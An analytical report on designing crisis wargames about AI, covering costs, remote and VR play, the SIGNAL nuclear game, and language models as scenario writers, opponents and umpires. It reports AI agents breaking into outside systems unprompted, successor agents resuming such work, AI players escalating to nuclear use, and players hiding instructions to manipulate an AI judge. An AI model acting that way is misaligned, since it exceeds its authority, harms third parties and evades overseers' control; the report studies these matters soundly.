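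A simulation with a short life has fewer runs over which to spread its cost. Say a prototype costs $5,000 to write and $250 a player to run, because an expert has to prepare and lead every session. A built game costs $200,000, the lower end of most Pentagon incentive-fund awards, but only $100 a player to run, because ordinary staff can use its tested materials. The built game saves $150 a player, so it needs 1,300 players to recover the extra $195,000. At 12 players a session, that is 109 sessions. Fitting them into three months would take more than one session a day and more ministers than any organiser could recruit.

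Revisions prolong a game's life but take time. The next table covers four years of use. In one version of the built game, the designers work the AI assumptions into the rules from the start, and each revision takes three months. In the other, they put the assumptions on separate cards, which they write in the last month of the build and can replace in a month.

| | One-week prototype | Built game, AI in the rules | Built game, AI on cards |
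|---|---|---|---|
| Use before first revision | Nearly 15 months | 3 months | 14 months |
| Cost of each revision | $5,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Revisions in four years | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Building and revising, total | $20,000 | $400,000 | $215,000 |
| Cost per player after 43 sessions | $289 | $875 | $517 |
| Cost per player after 300 sessions | $256 | $211 | $160 |
| Sessions needed to beat the prototype | – | 212 | 109 |

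The designers of Intelligence Rising ran 43 games in just under four years. For that many games, the prototype takes by far the least total work. At 300 sessions, both built games take less work than the prototype, and the version with cards takes much less. A training college that puts every new senior official through the same exercise might run that many. RAND has run "hundreds" of games, but in a two-hour format closer to the prototype.

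The result depends heavily on the $150 saving. If the built game also needs an expert in the room, as Intelligence Rising has so far, the saving disappears and the built game always costs more, however often people play it. It would then be justified only if each player learned more. Even with the saving, the version with cards costs 1.8 times as much per player as the prototype after 43 sessions. That might be reasonable for a few ministers whose decisions matter greatly, but it would be hard to justify for a general audience.

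The table also shows that total build time matters less than how old the AI assumptions are on the day of play. A team can spend a year on the roles, negotiation procedure and adjudication rules without shortening the simulation's useful life, provided it writes the claims about AI last.

### Stable rules and replaceable cards

RAND's Infinite Potential series uses one format for many scenarios. Smith and colleagues propose variants of Robot Insurgency that change one condition within a scenario, such as how well the country has protected its critical infrastructure. An organiser can then ask whether investing in that protection would have helped, without designing a new game.

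In an AI game, the cards would cover what the best models can do, how far behind the nearest rival is, which laws apply and which companies matter. Setting the crisis "a year from today" could keep its date from passing, but the cards' description of AI would still go out of date. A card written in 2025 about the AI of "next year" and used in 2027 would describe 2028 with the technology someone had expected for 2026.

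New cards can keep a game current only if the new technology fits the existing rules. In the CSIS game, both sides have a limited supply of tokens, and a token on the ports counts as much as one on prompt injection. Designers could easily replace "prompt injection" with a newer attack. But if AI made attacks so cheap that an attacker could hit all ten surfaces at once, the limit on tokens would be out of date, and designers would have to change the rule as well as the label. They can look for this problem by identifying the assumptions behind each rule about the cost, speed or number of AI systems.

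CSIS says the same approach could represent Iran, Russia, North Korea or non-state groups. The token rules would carry over easily. Building the opponent would take more work, since each new agent would need its own doctrine and record of past operations, and a small armed group may have left little of either.

### Prototypes that grow

Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form role-plays, and other designers can plan to develop their simulations in a similar way. The studio that made the *ARC-AGI-3* games is a useful model, though its games were puzzles rather than simulations of government. Each game went through a written concept, a prototype for colleagues, tests with outside players and a finished version. The team reviewed concepts together before anyone programmed them, which caught major design faults while they were still easy to fix. It first used Unity, a commercial game engine,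 but this made revisions too slow, so the team wrote a simpler engine that all the games shared. Developers were most productive when each worked on three or four games at different stages, and thinking of a good idea was often harder than building it.

A crisis simulation could follow the same path, starting with a one-page scenario, then a rehearsal with junior colleagues and a few sessions with officials, and only then professional materials or software. The later stages would take longer than they did for the puzzle studio, because every test of a crisis simulation needs a group of people. The studio could have a program play a game at random for up to a million steps to check that nobody could win by luck. Brynen points out that software written for one operating system can become almost unusable within a few years. He notes that adapting a commercial hobby game can sometimes keep the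 cost down, but not every subject has a suitable one.

Before spending $200,000 on the next stage, the organisers could replace the AI cards and run the prototype again with a new group. If the new players divide over the same choice, the disagreement probably does not depend on this year's models and is worth building rules around. If they do not, the organisers can avoid spending the money on it.

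### Revising on a schedule

Someone has to keep the game's cards current, and a team that plans to do this can still fall behind. The AI Futures Project intends to update its forecasts regularly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its update for the second quarter of 2026, came out late because the staff had been busy publishing *AI 2040* and a post on regulation and had changes to their forecasting model to finish. The forecast timelines were only slightly shorter than before. A small team will often have the same problem, because the people who should revise the old game are already working on the next one.

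A fixed date also suits this field poorly, because AI can change little for months and then a lot in a week. It would help to write on the back of each card the event that would make it wrong. For a card that says no AI has broken into an outside company's systems without being told to, that event would have been OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. A junior staff member could check the whole set in an hour or two before each booking, and the team would rewrite only the cards that were no longer true.

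Frequent changes make the sessions harder to compare. Organisers should number each version and record which one each group played, especially if they plan to pool the results. News events can also make sessions harder to compare. Officials who played Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 were imagining an AI that attacks without orders. A group that plays it now has read about one in the news, and may be calmer or more frightened for reasons unrelated to the game.

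## What changes when a simulation runs online, in software or in a headset?

A virtual simulation may use remote play, software or a headset, and an organiser can choose any of them without the others.

### Playing at a distance

Organisers learned a lot about remote play in 2020, when the pandemic closed their usual rooms. CNA, which runs the Center for Naval Analyses, postponed or cancelled all its in-person wargames that spring. In CNA's *The Challenge of Virtual Wargaming* (2020), lead designer Jeremy Sepinsky argues that a good wargame consists of many conversations at once. Players who sit next to each other swap information, test it on others and bring the better ideas back to the whole group. On a video call only one person can speak at a time, and the others can read their email, fold laundry or watch their children.

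Officials would probably miss these side conversations more than most players would. In a game like Robot Insurgency, the Treasury player might want to ask the defence player quietly whether a plan makes sense before proposing it to the President. Online, the Treasury player has to ask in front of everyone, or type a private message and hope the defence player notices it.

Sepinsky also thinks that large groups work better in person but small ones work better online. In a conference centre, a large group corrects its own mistakes, and people with nothing to do find something useful. In a small group on a call, everyone can see who has stopped taking part. Text chat restores some of the lost conversation and leaves a written record for the analysts, but few people can follow the chat and the speaker at the same time. Breakout rooms can cut teams off from each other, and the facilitator has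 to monitor them all to know when to move on. An organiser with 14 players might therefore do better with two online games of seven.

Organisers of remote games were often pleased with them. *May Madness* (Gordon, Benitez and Joyner, 2020) describes how Marine Corps University staff, who had to move a large planning exercise online, moved other courses forward to gain time for rehearsal. They had hoped to preserve a good part of the in-person experience, and Joyner's summary on the blog Outside the Beltway reports that they got "much more than that", because the online format brought in more people from other agencies. The Fletcher School, a graduate school of international affairs, ran its annual SIMULEX game remotely for more than 80 students after two months of planning. These are organisers' own reports, but they show that a large remote game is possible.

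The clearest gain from running a simulation online is that lower travel costs let more people take part. Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* recommends remote games partly for this reason. A British minister or a laboratory engineer in California could more easily join a game in Washington, though a member of Congress who is already at the Capitol that day would benefit less.

Secrecy is harder to preserve online. Modern War Institute's *Going Virtual* notes that classified work was especially difficult during the pandemic. Even in an unclassified game, organisers can send reporters out of a physical room, but they cannot be sure who is listening in a player's home or whether somebody is recording. The automatic record is useful to analysts, but it may make politicians more careful about what they say.

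### Rules inside a program

When an umpire rules that a plan has failed, the players can ask why. Brynen warns that software makes this harder because the rules are in code that players cannot see, a problem he calls "black-boxing". Players may not understand what caused an outcome, and they are less able to challenge the assumptions behind it.

Suppose ministers in a digital game order a shutdown of infected data centres, and the screen shows that the shutdown contained 34 per cent of the AI agents. The programmer may have assumed that foreign governments would refuse to help, or that the agents copy themselves every hour. A minister who cannot tell which assumption limited the containment might leave wanting faster shutdown switches, when the limit came from the assumption about foreign governments.

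Good graphics can make this worse. Brynen cites a 1991 RAND study warning that enthusiasm for technology and growing computer power could hide serious flaws in combat models. The historian Matthew Caffrey describes the danger as getting "the wrong answer faster and with more persuasive graphics".

A designer can reduce the problem by showing the calculation after each result, or letting players change an assumption and rerun the turn. Coded rules also cover only the actions somebody foresaw, and this limit is harder to get around. A person, or perhaps a language model, still has to interpret a move like sending children with blankets against robotic vehicles.

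Software can also become very expensive. The US military spent almost $1 billion trying to link its simulations through the Joint Simulation System (JSIMS). Few organisers have so many simulations to connect, but a crisis game that linked separate models of the power grid, the banks and the spread of an AI agent would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

Software is most useful in games with a lot to keep track of. Floros (2025), in *Wired for War (#Not)*, points out that players of manual games spend much of their effort remembering rules, moving counters and working out how much fuel an aircraft has left. A program can do this work and apply the rules equally to everyone. Floros contrasts this with the Japanese wargames before Midway, in which a senior umpire brought a sunken aircraft carrier back into play. A program can also repeat a scenario many times, which helps show whether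 a surprising result was typical or a fluke.

Floros, a retired Greek vice admiral, advises a wargame software company, but he accepts that most digital systems are hard to learn. He also accepts that manual games suit strategic, poorly defined problems better, while digital games suit lower-level combat with known formulas. A cabinet-level AI emergency is plainly strategic and poorly defined. As a compromise, he proposes a hybrid in which people make decisions around a table and an expert operator enters them into the software. Ministers then don't have to learn the program, but they still need someone to explain its results.

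### SIGNAL, a nuclear crisis in a web browser

SIGNAL is an online game designed to produce data. The Project on Nuclear Gaming, a partnership between the University of California, Berkeley, and the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore laboratories, began developing the online version in May 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *SIGNAL wins 'best student game'*. The public could play it a year later.

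Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, explain the rules. Three players lead the fictional countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has none, but gets better starting resources and a bonus point. The game has five rounds, each with three phases:

- **Signalling.** Players place up to 12 tokens where they might act and pay to lay out up to eight cards face down. The back of a card reveals only whether the action is nuclear, conventional or a building project. Players can threaten, bargain and bluff.
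- **Resolution.** In turn, players match a card to a token and carry out the action, or pass.
- **Upkeep.** The program updates territory, resources, income and scores.

Players score points for buildings, for resources and for losing as little home territory as possible. The program handles only the formal actions, so players can negotiate whatever they like in the chat window. Some proposed promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and some made alliances and broke them.

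The designers made the countries fictional to study the players' strategy, not their opinions of real states. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) recall in *Wargames as Data* that players still treated a large country at the top of an unlabelled map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, so the team redrew the map and avoided using red for any country.

The software records every move and message, including tokens that a player places and then removes, perhaps because a rival's threat has worked. A notetaker would probably miss such a reversal. Players of the board version had to fill in data sheets themselves, and important spoken exchanges could go unrecorded.

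### What the SIGNAL experiment found

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL to ask whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have special effects such as a small explosion or an electromagnetic pulse, make nuclear war more likely. In 209 games Green and Purple had only large nuclear weapons, and in 216 they also had tailored ones. The 425 games had 1,275 players, counting repeat players once for each game they played.

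The tailored weapons made almost no measurable difference. Reddie and Goldblum's coefficients imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games under both conditions. When they left out the last round, in which players need not fear retaliation, the figures were about 61 per cent without tailored weapons and 66 per cent with them, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Across all rounds, the odds of nuclear use were 2 per cent higher with tailored weapons, but the 95 per cent margin of error runs from about a third lower to more than half higher. The dataset was the largest from wargaming that its makers knew of, but it was too small to show whether tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely.

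Reddie and Goldblum also put similar crises to 208 people in a written survey, where the effect was large. Their coefficients imply that about 33 per cent of respondents recommended nuclear use when they had only large weapons, and 64 per cent when they also had tailored ones. But respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's first choice, the figures fell to about 9 and 15 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. An official who ticks an option on a form may not choose it when a rival can strike back, but the survey and the game differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered.

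The 73 per cent figure does not show how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons, because the designers deliberately priced nuclear attacks similarly to other attacks and left players to create their own taboos. They also made the final scoring zero-sum, so one player's gain is another's loss. Letchford and colleagues list attempts at a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible, among the "problematic" ways people played, though a legislator might consider that tie the best possible outcome.

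#### Experts, the public and the board game

Reddie and Goldblum found that games with more players who had expertise or a background in national security differed only negligibly from games with fewer. One exception was that games with more players from national security jobs were more likely to include the use of a large nuclear weapon. This is useful evidence about people with relevant jobs, but they are not cabinet members. Researchers at RAND objected in a letter to *Science* that data from the public are of little use for understanding international conflict. In Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, Reddie replied that this is a testable theory and that RAND has no data to support it.

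SIGNAL also allows a rare but weak comparison between remote and in-person play. The three countries won about equally often online, while Orange won considerably more often on the board. Letchford and colleagues cannot say whether people played differently or the board sample was just too small. They report 32 board games in one passage and 26 in another, against well over 400 online. Differences in players or time limits could also explain the result. Lakkaraju and Reddie (2019), in *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis*, list board sessions for students, academics and professionals, whereas the online game also recruited paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and anyone who found the website. Only the online phases had strict time limits.

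Including instruction, the board game took four hours and the online game took one. But the online game needs three people to play at the same time, and Goldblum admits that it is "hard to orient to". In early tests of the board game, the team found that a practice round with no consequences was worth the time it took from data collection, because players without one made poor first moves that affected the rest of the game.

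*Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) matches each version to its players, since the project did not expect one format to suit everyone.

| Version of SIGNAL | Intended players | Who or what decides outcomes | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Elite | A control team | Notes and narrative |
| Board game | Knowledgeable and expert | Written rules | Players' data sheets |
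| Online game | Anyone | Written rules, in code | Automatic log and chat |
| Survey | Selected respondents | Nothing, as there is no interaction | Answers to questions |

So the team that built the software planned to put its most senior players around a table with human umpires. Sandia has since begun to adapt SIGNAL's technology into ASSENT, an online game in which NATO staff practise reaching consensus in a crisis. That seems a better use of software for officials, because the consensus procedure already has fixed rules.

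### The Nuclear Biscuit

In the Nuclear Biscuit, the player puts on a virtual-reality headset and plays the US president. An alarm sounds, and a voice announces a national emergency and asks the president to follow a military officer (D'Agostino, 2022, *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*). Early warning systems report missiles heading for the United States. The president has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where one of the designers works. The simulation ends when an aide displays the launch codes, so the player never learns what happens next.

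Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the Hamburg institute designed the experience to find out which options people consider valid and what information and advice influence them. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The research consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations.

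Players could invent their own response, but few did. Kütt told the *Guardian*'s Julian Borger, in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that the great majority so far had chosen one of the three options on offer. Borger rejected all three and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining arsenal, to be carried out only after the first missiles had landed, which would prove the attack was real.

Weiner and Kütt (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Biscuit* that their results call into question whether any US president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike. The experiment does make it hard to assume that a person in this position will calmly weigh costs and benefits. But a student in a headset has not had a president's briefings or years in office, so the sample doesn't support a conclusion about "any US president". Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the play and the interviews, due for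 release in December 2025, so other researchers may be able to examine the evidence more closely.

#### What the headset adds

People's choices may depend on the list of options rather than the headset. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose "no launch" when it is listed, while most choose some form of retaliation when it is not. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a related effect, in which an otherwise unacceptable option looks attractive compared with another. A strike that kills 5 million people may seem restrained next to one that kills 45 million. To separate the effect of the headset from that of the options, researchers would need a second group that got the same script, clock and options on an ordinary screen. Princeton's description of the project mentions no such group.

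Immersion probably teaches something that a briefing cannot. Players find out how little they can absorb in the 15 minutes a president has, while sirens sound and information is missing. Learning their own limits could change how officials prepare. A facilitator with a loud clock and a stack of contradictory messages could teach some of this more cheaply.

Strong feeling is easier to demonstrate. Richard Burt, a former US arms control negotiator, said of the simulation that people "come out a changed person", but that doesn't show whether their new opinions are better founded than their old ones. The sponsors also have a view about what people should conclude. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* calls for an end to launching on warning of an attack, and quotes Weiner as wanting both to raise awareness of the dangers of US policy and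 to study behaviour.

In January 2022, Weiner and Kütt took the Nuclear Biscuit to Capitol Hill for four days, where legislators from both parties and more than 30 senior staff tried it, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. A nuclear launch suits a headset unusually well because one person has to decide within minutes. In RAND's AI scenarios, by contrast, a dozen people argue about what is happening and who should act, and a headset would hide their faces from one another.

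### A legislator with two hours

A legislator with two hours should usually spend them in a room with other players and a human facilitator. Decisions in an AI crisis depend on bargaining and unplanned moves, which are the first things lost on a video call or in software. Reddie and colleagues also warn that policymakers may be put off by complex rules that hobby players enjoy. Software can still help, for example by tracking computing power or recording decisions, if a staff member operates it and can explain each result in a sentence.

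Remote play is the best substitute for meeting in person when the right people are in different cities. The organiser should keep the group to perhaps six or seven, give pairs of players a private channel, and agree beforehand on what to record. A self-service game such as SIGNAL would fit into the time, but players would spend much of the first hour learning the rules, and the legislator would practise with tokens and hexagons instead of a decision that Congress might face.

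A headset works best as a short opening to a discussion about time pressure. Even a 15-minute session would take three hours if 12 legislators had to share one headset, so the organiser would have to bring several.

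## Can language models write, play or judge a simulation?

A crisis simulation needs someone to write the briefing, speak for the other side, rule on the players' actions and write up the discussion afterwards. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce text for all four jobs. An organiser can give a model one job and leave the others to people.

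Unlike older game software, a language model can also respond to moves that no programmer foresaw. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of language models in "open-ended" wargames, where players can try anything.

### Drafting scenarios and materials

An organiser can use a language model to draft a scenario by giving it an outline, the roles and the decision the players should face, then asking for briefings, intelligence reports and news items. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, consider this the most immediate use of models in wargaming. They also suggest having the model predict the players' questions, draft answers and check the scenario for contradictions before anyone plays it.

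A model could help a good deal between turns. The makers of the one-page AGI game, for example, have only a few minutes to write each new set of scenarios. If a model drafted the scenarios in a minute, they could spend the rest of the break correcting them.

Panda and Reddie expect large savings but do not measure any. A matrix game is already quick to write, so a model can save a few days at most. The designers of Intelligence Rising spent much of their three years testing the game with real players, and a model would not have shortened that testing by much.

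In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross put the price of a typical US government wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Organisers have to fly in expert players, who are often overbooked, and can rarely recruit people connected to the Chinese or Russian governments. Jensen and his colleagues propose training models to play some of these roles. Organisers would spend more on data and less on travel and fees, and could run several short games instead of one so expensive that it has to succeed.

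They also want models to write many different starting conditions. They argue that human designers tend to begin with the worst case, in which China has already mobilised and American forces are in the wrong place, so every path leads to war. Varying the opening would show which results depend on it. This would be useful for AI crises too. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a private channel to China, but they all started from the same attack on the United States, so that result may depend on the opening.

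The article argues its case but doesn't test it, and Tadross works for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the US government. Small games such as Intelligence Rising also cost far less to run, so there is less money to save. 20 scenarios from one model may also be less varied than they look. Panda and Reddie think published writing on nuclear strategy leans heavily towards threats and resolve, so a model trained on it could give every scenario the same slant. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing what varies between scenarios, such as who attacks and how much time the government has, and leaving only the details to the model.

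### Snow Globe's assistants

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, a system for open-ended games. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the original design, in which an AI, a person or both together can handle any stage of a game. One of the paper's case studies is a tabletop exercise about an AI incident.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA ran in April 2025 to study how intelligence officers might work with AI. Six people developed a response to a geopolitical crisis among countries with fictional names. Each had help from AI assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could choose from six assistant personas. The Pacifist preferred the least aggressive option and the Aggressor the most aggressive. The Tactician dealt with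 immediate problems and the Strategist with long-term ones. Of the other two, one offered detailed plans and the other broad priorities.

Players used the assistants to understand the scenario, look up facts, compare courses of action and draft recommendations. Three-quarters of survey respondents said an assistant had suggested something they had not considered. Such suggestions could be useful in a RAND game, where players discuss options that the organisers wrote in advance. A minister who dislikes all of those options could ask an assistant for another.

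The survey is very small. Its figures cannot come from all six players, because three-quarters of six is four and a half. The figures, including the average rating of 4.25 out of 5, are consistent with four replies. Brennan and colleagues do not say whether the players were intelligence officers. All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but only one player, who had much more experience with AI, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

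An earlier trial used Mistral 7B, a small model whose training data ended in 2022. Some players treated it like a search engine and became frustrated when it could not provide current information. Long answers were another problem. GPT-4o sometimes wrote more than 1,000 words, which would take about four minutes to read, or nearly half of each person's share of a two-hour game with 14 players.

Brennan and colleagues regard "hallucination", models' tendency to state false things plausibly, as an advantage in a wargame. Snow Globe could invent believable details about the fictional countries' politics from a little background, but invented details are much less welcome in a game about real countries.

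### An AI plays Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an AI play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors near Svalbard, inside the zone where Norway controls economic activity. The allies must decide whether it is a commercial project or a military encroachment.

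An ordinary version of ChatGPT, which Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0", played the Russian side using a long set of instructions. Each turn, it had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of institutions such as the defence ministry and the security services, and the risk of escalation, then produce a single national decision. A penalty for escalation combined the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Events could change the weights slightly. If NATO used force, for example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1.

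The attachés had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, although individual countries could still act. A game master checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and ran underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés split between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. Wolfe reasonably counts this as a success, because the AI gave them a specific problem that divided the alliance. Its fast replies also kept them under pressure.

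Four outside experts on Russia reviewed the game. They and the attachés recognised much of the behaviour of the game's Russia, but found it too calm and well organised. It never made a nuclear threat or personally approached another head of state, and its operations never suffered from corruption or poor communications. At one point it proposed an Arctic environmental conference with no apparent purpose. Some participants also felt it increased the pressure whatever NATO did.

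The instructions probably explain part of this, because they penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Vladimir Putin's temperament. The game is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would have behaved cautiously without those instructions. Wolfe reports no comparison game in which human experts played Russia, so it is also unclear whether they would have challenged the attachés more.

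The AI also got facts wrong. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a 1974 maritime safety convention, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Poland does not buy. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes. However, attachés are unusually good at catching them, and a legislator new to the subject might have believed that the convention allowed the safety zone.

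Wolfe recommends checking the AI's facts before players see them and making it list the alternatives it rejected. Wolfe also recommends giving the AI a clear objective from the start, which the game master can see, and a profile of the leader it plays that says, for example, how humiliation affects his decisions. These changes would probably make the opponent more interesting to play against. But if the designers write in the profile that a humiliated Putin takes greater risks, they learn nothing about the real Putin when the AI takes greater risks after a humiliation.

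### Do models choose what people would choose?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study, compared how national security experts and language models responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 107 experts played in 21 teams, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played simulated teams. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for only 8.

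The models could reproduce many of the experts' choices but not the way the experts argued. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

Both models are now far out of date. Snow Globe's personas, which ran on GPT-4o, did give distinctly different advice, so models have probably improved at playing a character. However, Brennan and colleagues describe examples rather than a controlled test.

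In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on four simulations that groups of US graduate students had already played. The simulations covered the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and the models did no better than that in the second round.

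Solopova and colleagues suggest that models' choices differ more from people's as a crisis becomes more complicated, but the way the simulation was run may be a simpler explanation. The human players, who were students, heard and discussed the results of the first round before making their next choices, whereas the printed instructions asked each model for both rounds at once. If the researchers used those instructions as printed, the models chose their second move without knowing what had followed the first. One model also decided for every country in the simulation, while each group of students decided for one. Even without these differences, students are a doubtful guide to how a real foreign minister would act.

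All six models mostly justified their actions in terms of stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned openly about overpowering a rival. An organiser who wants a ruthless opponent will probably have to specify that in the instructions.

### Games between AI players

Other experiments have given the opposite impression. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported hard-to-predict escalation in a 2024 test of five models. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie report that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

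League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected a similar result from their own game between AI players but did not get it. Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, avoided war in the first version and again in the second, which gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

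Panda and Reddie blame the models' training text for escalation. They argue that strategists have written much about making threats but little about ending a nuclear war early or accepting defeat. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objectives designers give the players. They ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They say they cannot tell which difference mattered, and propose running one model a few hundred times to find out.

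This uncertainty complicates Wolfe's advice to give an AI opponent a clear objective. A goal may make its moves more purposeful, but it may also turn a crisis into a nuclear war. Organisers should try the exact wording of the objective in several test games before any officials play.

AI players speed up testing. League and Dawson say AI players can finish hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months to finish dozens. But a thousand games with one model will repeat that model's bias a thousand times. League and Dawson compare this to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They also found that models sometimes reproduce historical events regardless of what has happened in the game. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812.

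### Deciding outcomes

A model can also act as the umpire. It reads a player's action and the arguments for and against it, then decides what happens or sets the odds for a dice roll. This takes seconds, which would help a facilitator with a dozen people waiting. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes a system for leisure role-playing games in which one model tells the story and another judges whether the players follow the rules. The system keeps a running summary to help the models keep track of important events. If such a summary left out a promise from the first turn, the model might rule on the fourth turn as if nobody had made it.

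Players can try to manipulate an AI judge, for instance by hiding an instruction to it in their move. *CriticaLLM* tested its judge against 11 types of attack. Ministers may be less inclined than hobby players to cheat this way.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) proposes that anyone who uses an AI judge, including to grade other AI systems' work, should borrow methods from wargaming. Its experiment used 378 player actions from nine games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Each player had claimed some chance of success, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the original die rolls and changed only the umpire, so any difference in the outcome came from the umpire's ruling.

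In one example, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, 60 per cent meant a target of 9, and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll. The total of 12 beat the target, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, set the target at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

Epstein tried four methods. Apart from the fixed rules and the panel, each used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in turn.

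| Method | Who sets the odds | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Outcomes that change when the same judge rules again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | – | None |
| Semi-rigid | The rulebook, with adjustments by one AI | About 5% | 3–6% |
| Free | One AI | 10–12% | 14–16% |
| Panel | The middle estimate of four AIs | 11% | Not measured |

As expected, judges that started from a rule were more consistent than those that ruled freely. When judges ruled freely, switching to another company's model changed the outcome only about three percentage points more often than asking the same model twice, and with nine games even that difference is uncertain. An organiser should therefore decide how much freedom to give the judge before choosing a model.

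The total number of successes can hide these changes, even though each one matters to the player whose action it affects. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but successes rose by only eight, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures.

Some of the exercise's conclusions were also far less stable than others. The finding that the next generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work depended on 15 rulings across the nine games, and its frequency changed each time Epstein asked a judge to rule again. The finding that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents rested on 190 rulings and hardly changed. The AI judges' answers gave little indication of this instability, since the four panel members could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings.

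Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, and no human umpires ruled on the same actions for comparison. The rulebook is also questionable because it starts from the player's own estimate, so a player who boldly claims a 90 per cent chance gets an easier target than a more honest colleague. Epstein works for the Long Game Project, which built the exercise.

In a live game with officials, the model could suggest odds and list the arguments it considered, while a human facilitator makes the ruling and explains it. Panda and Reddie also prefer to use models to assist the umpire. Epstein describes a technique from Mouat, the British wargaming officer, that needs no AI. Everyone estimates the odds privately and reveals their number at the same time, so a junior official cannot copy the deputy secretary. The group then takes the middle number.

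Epstein wants an "adjudication statement" published for every exercise with an AI judge. It would list the method, the exact model, how often the model contradicts itself, how many of its rulings a person checked, and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. The last item would improve reports on human-run games too, because a reader should know if "the treaty collapsed" rests on one dice roll in the third turn.

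### Summarising the game

After the game, a model can read the transcript and the notetakers' records and draft the after-action report. Panda and Reddie say wargames can produce hundreds of pages of notes. They suggest using models to find patterns across teams and to identify moments when players' stated reasons did not fit their decisions. They don't estimate the time saved, but it could be considerable, since research centres can take a long time to deliver reports after Pentagon games.

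Solopova and colleagues used GPT-4o for similar work, labelling the type of argument in each explanation the other models gave. People familiar with the simulations reviewed a sample, but the researchers do not report how often these reviewers disagreed with the labels, which an organiser would need to know before trusting the method.

A summary could also make a group look more united than it was. Wolfe attributes part of the AI Russia's restraint to language models' tendency to produce reasonable, consensus-style text. If the same tendency affects summaries, an angry dispute between the Treasury and defence players might be described as a difference of emphasis. The organisers can ask the model to attach the relevant transcript passage to every finding, and have the notetaker check each one. The notetaker will also remember things the transcript leaves out, such as who stopped talking after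 the President's player lost patience.

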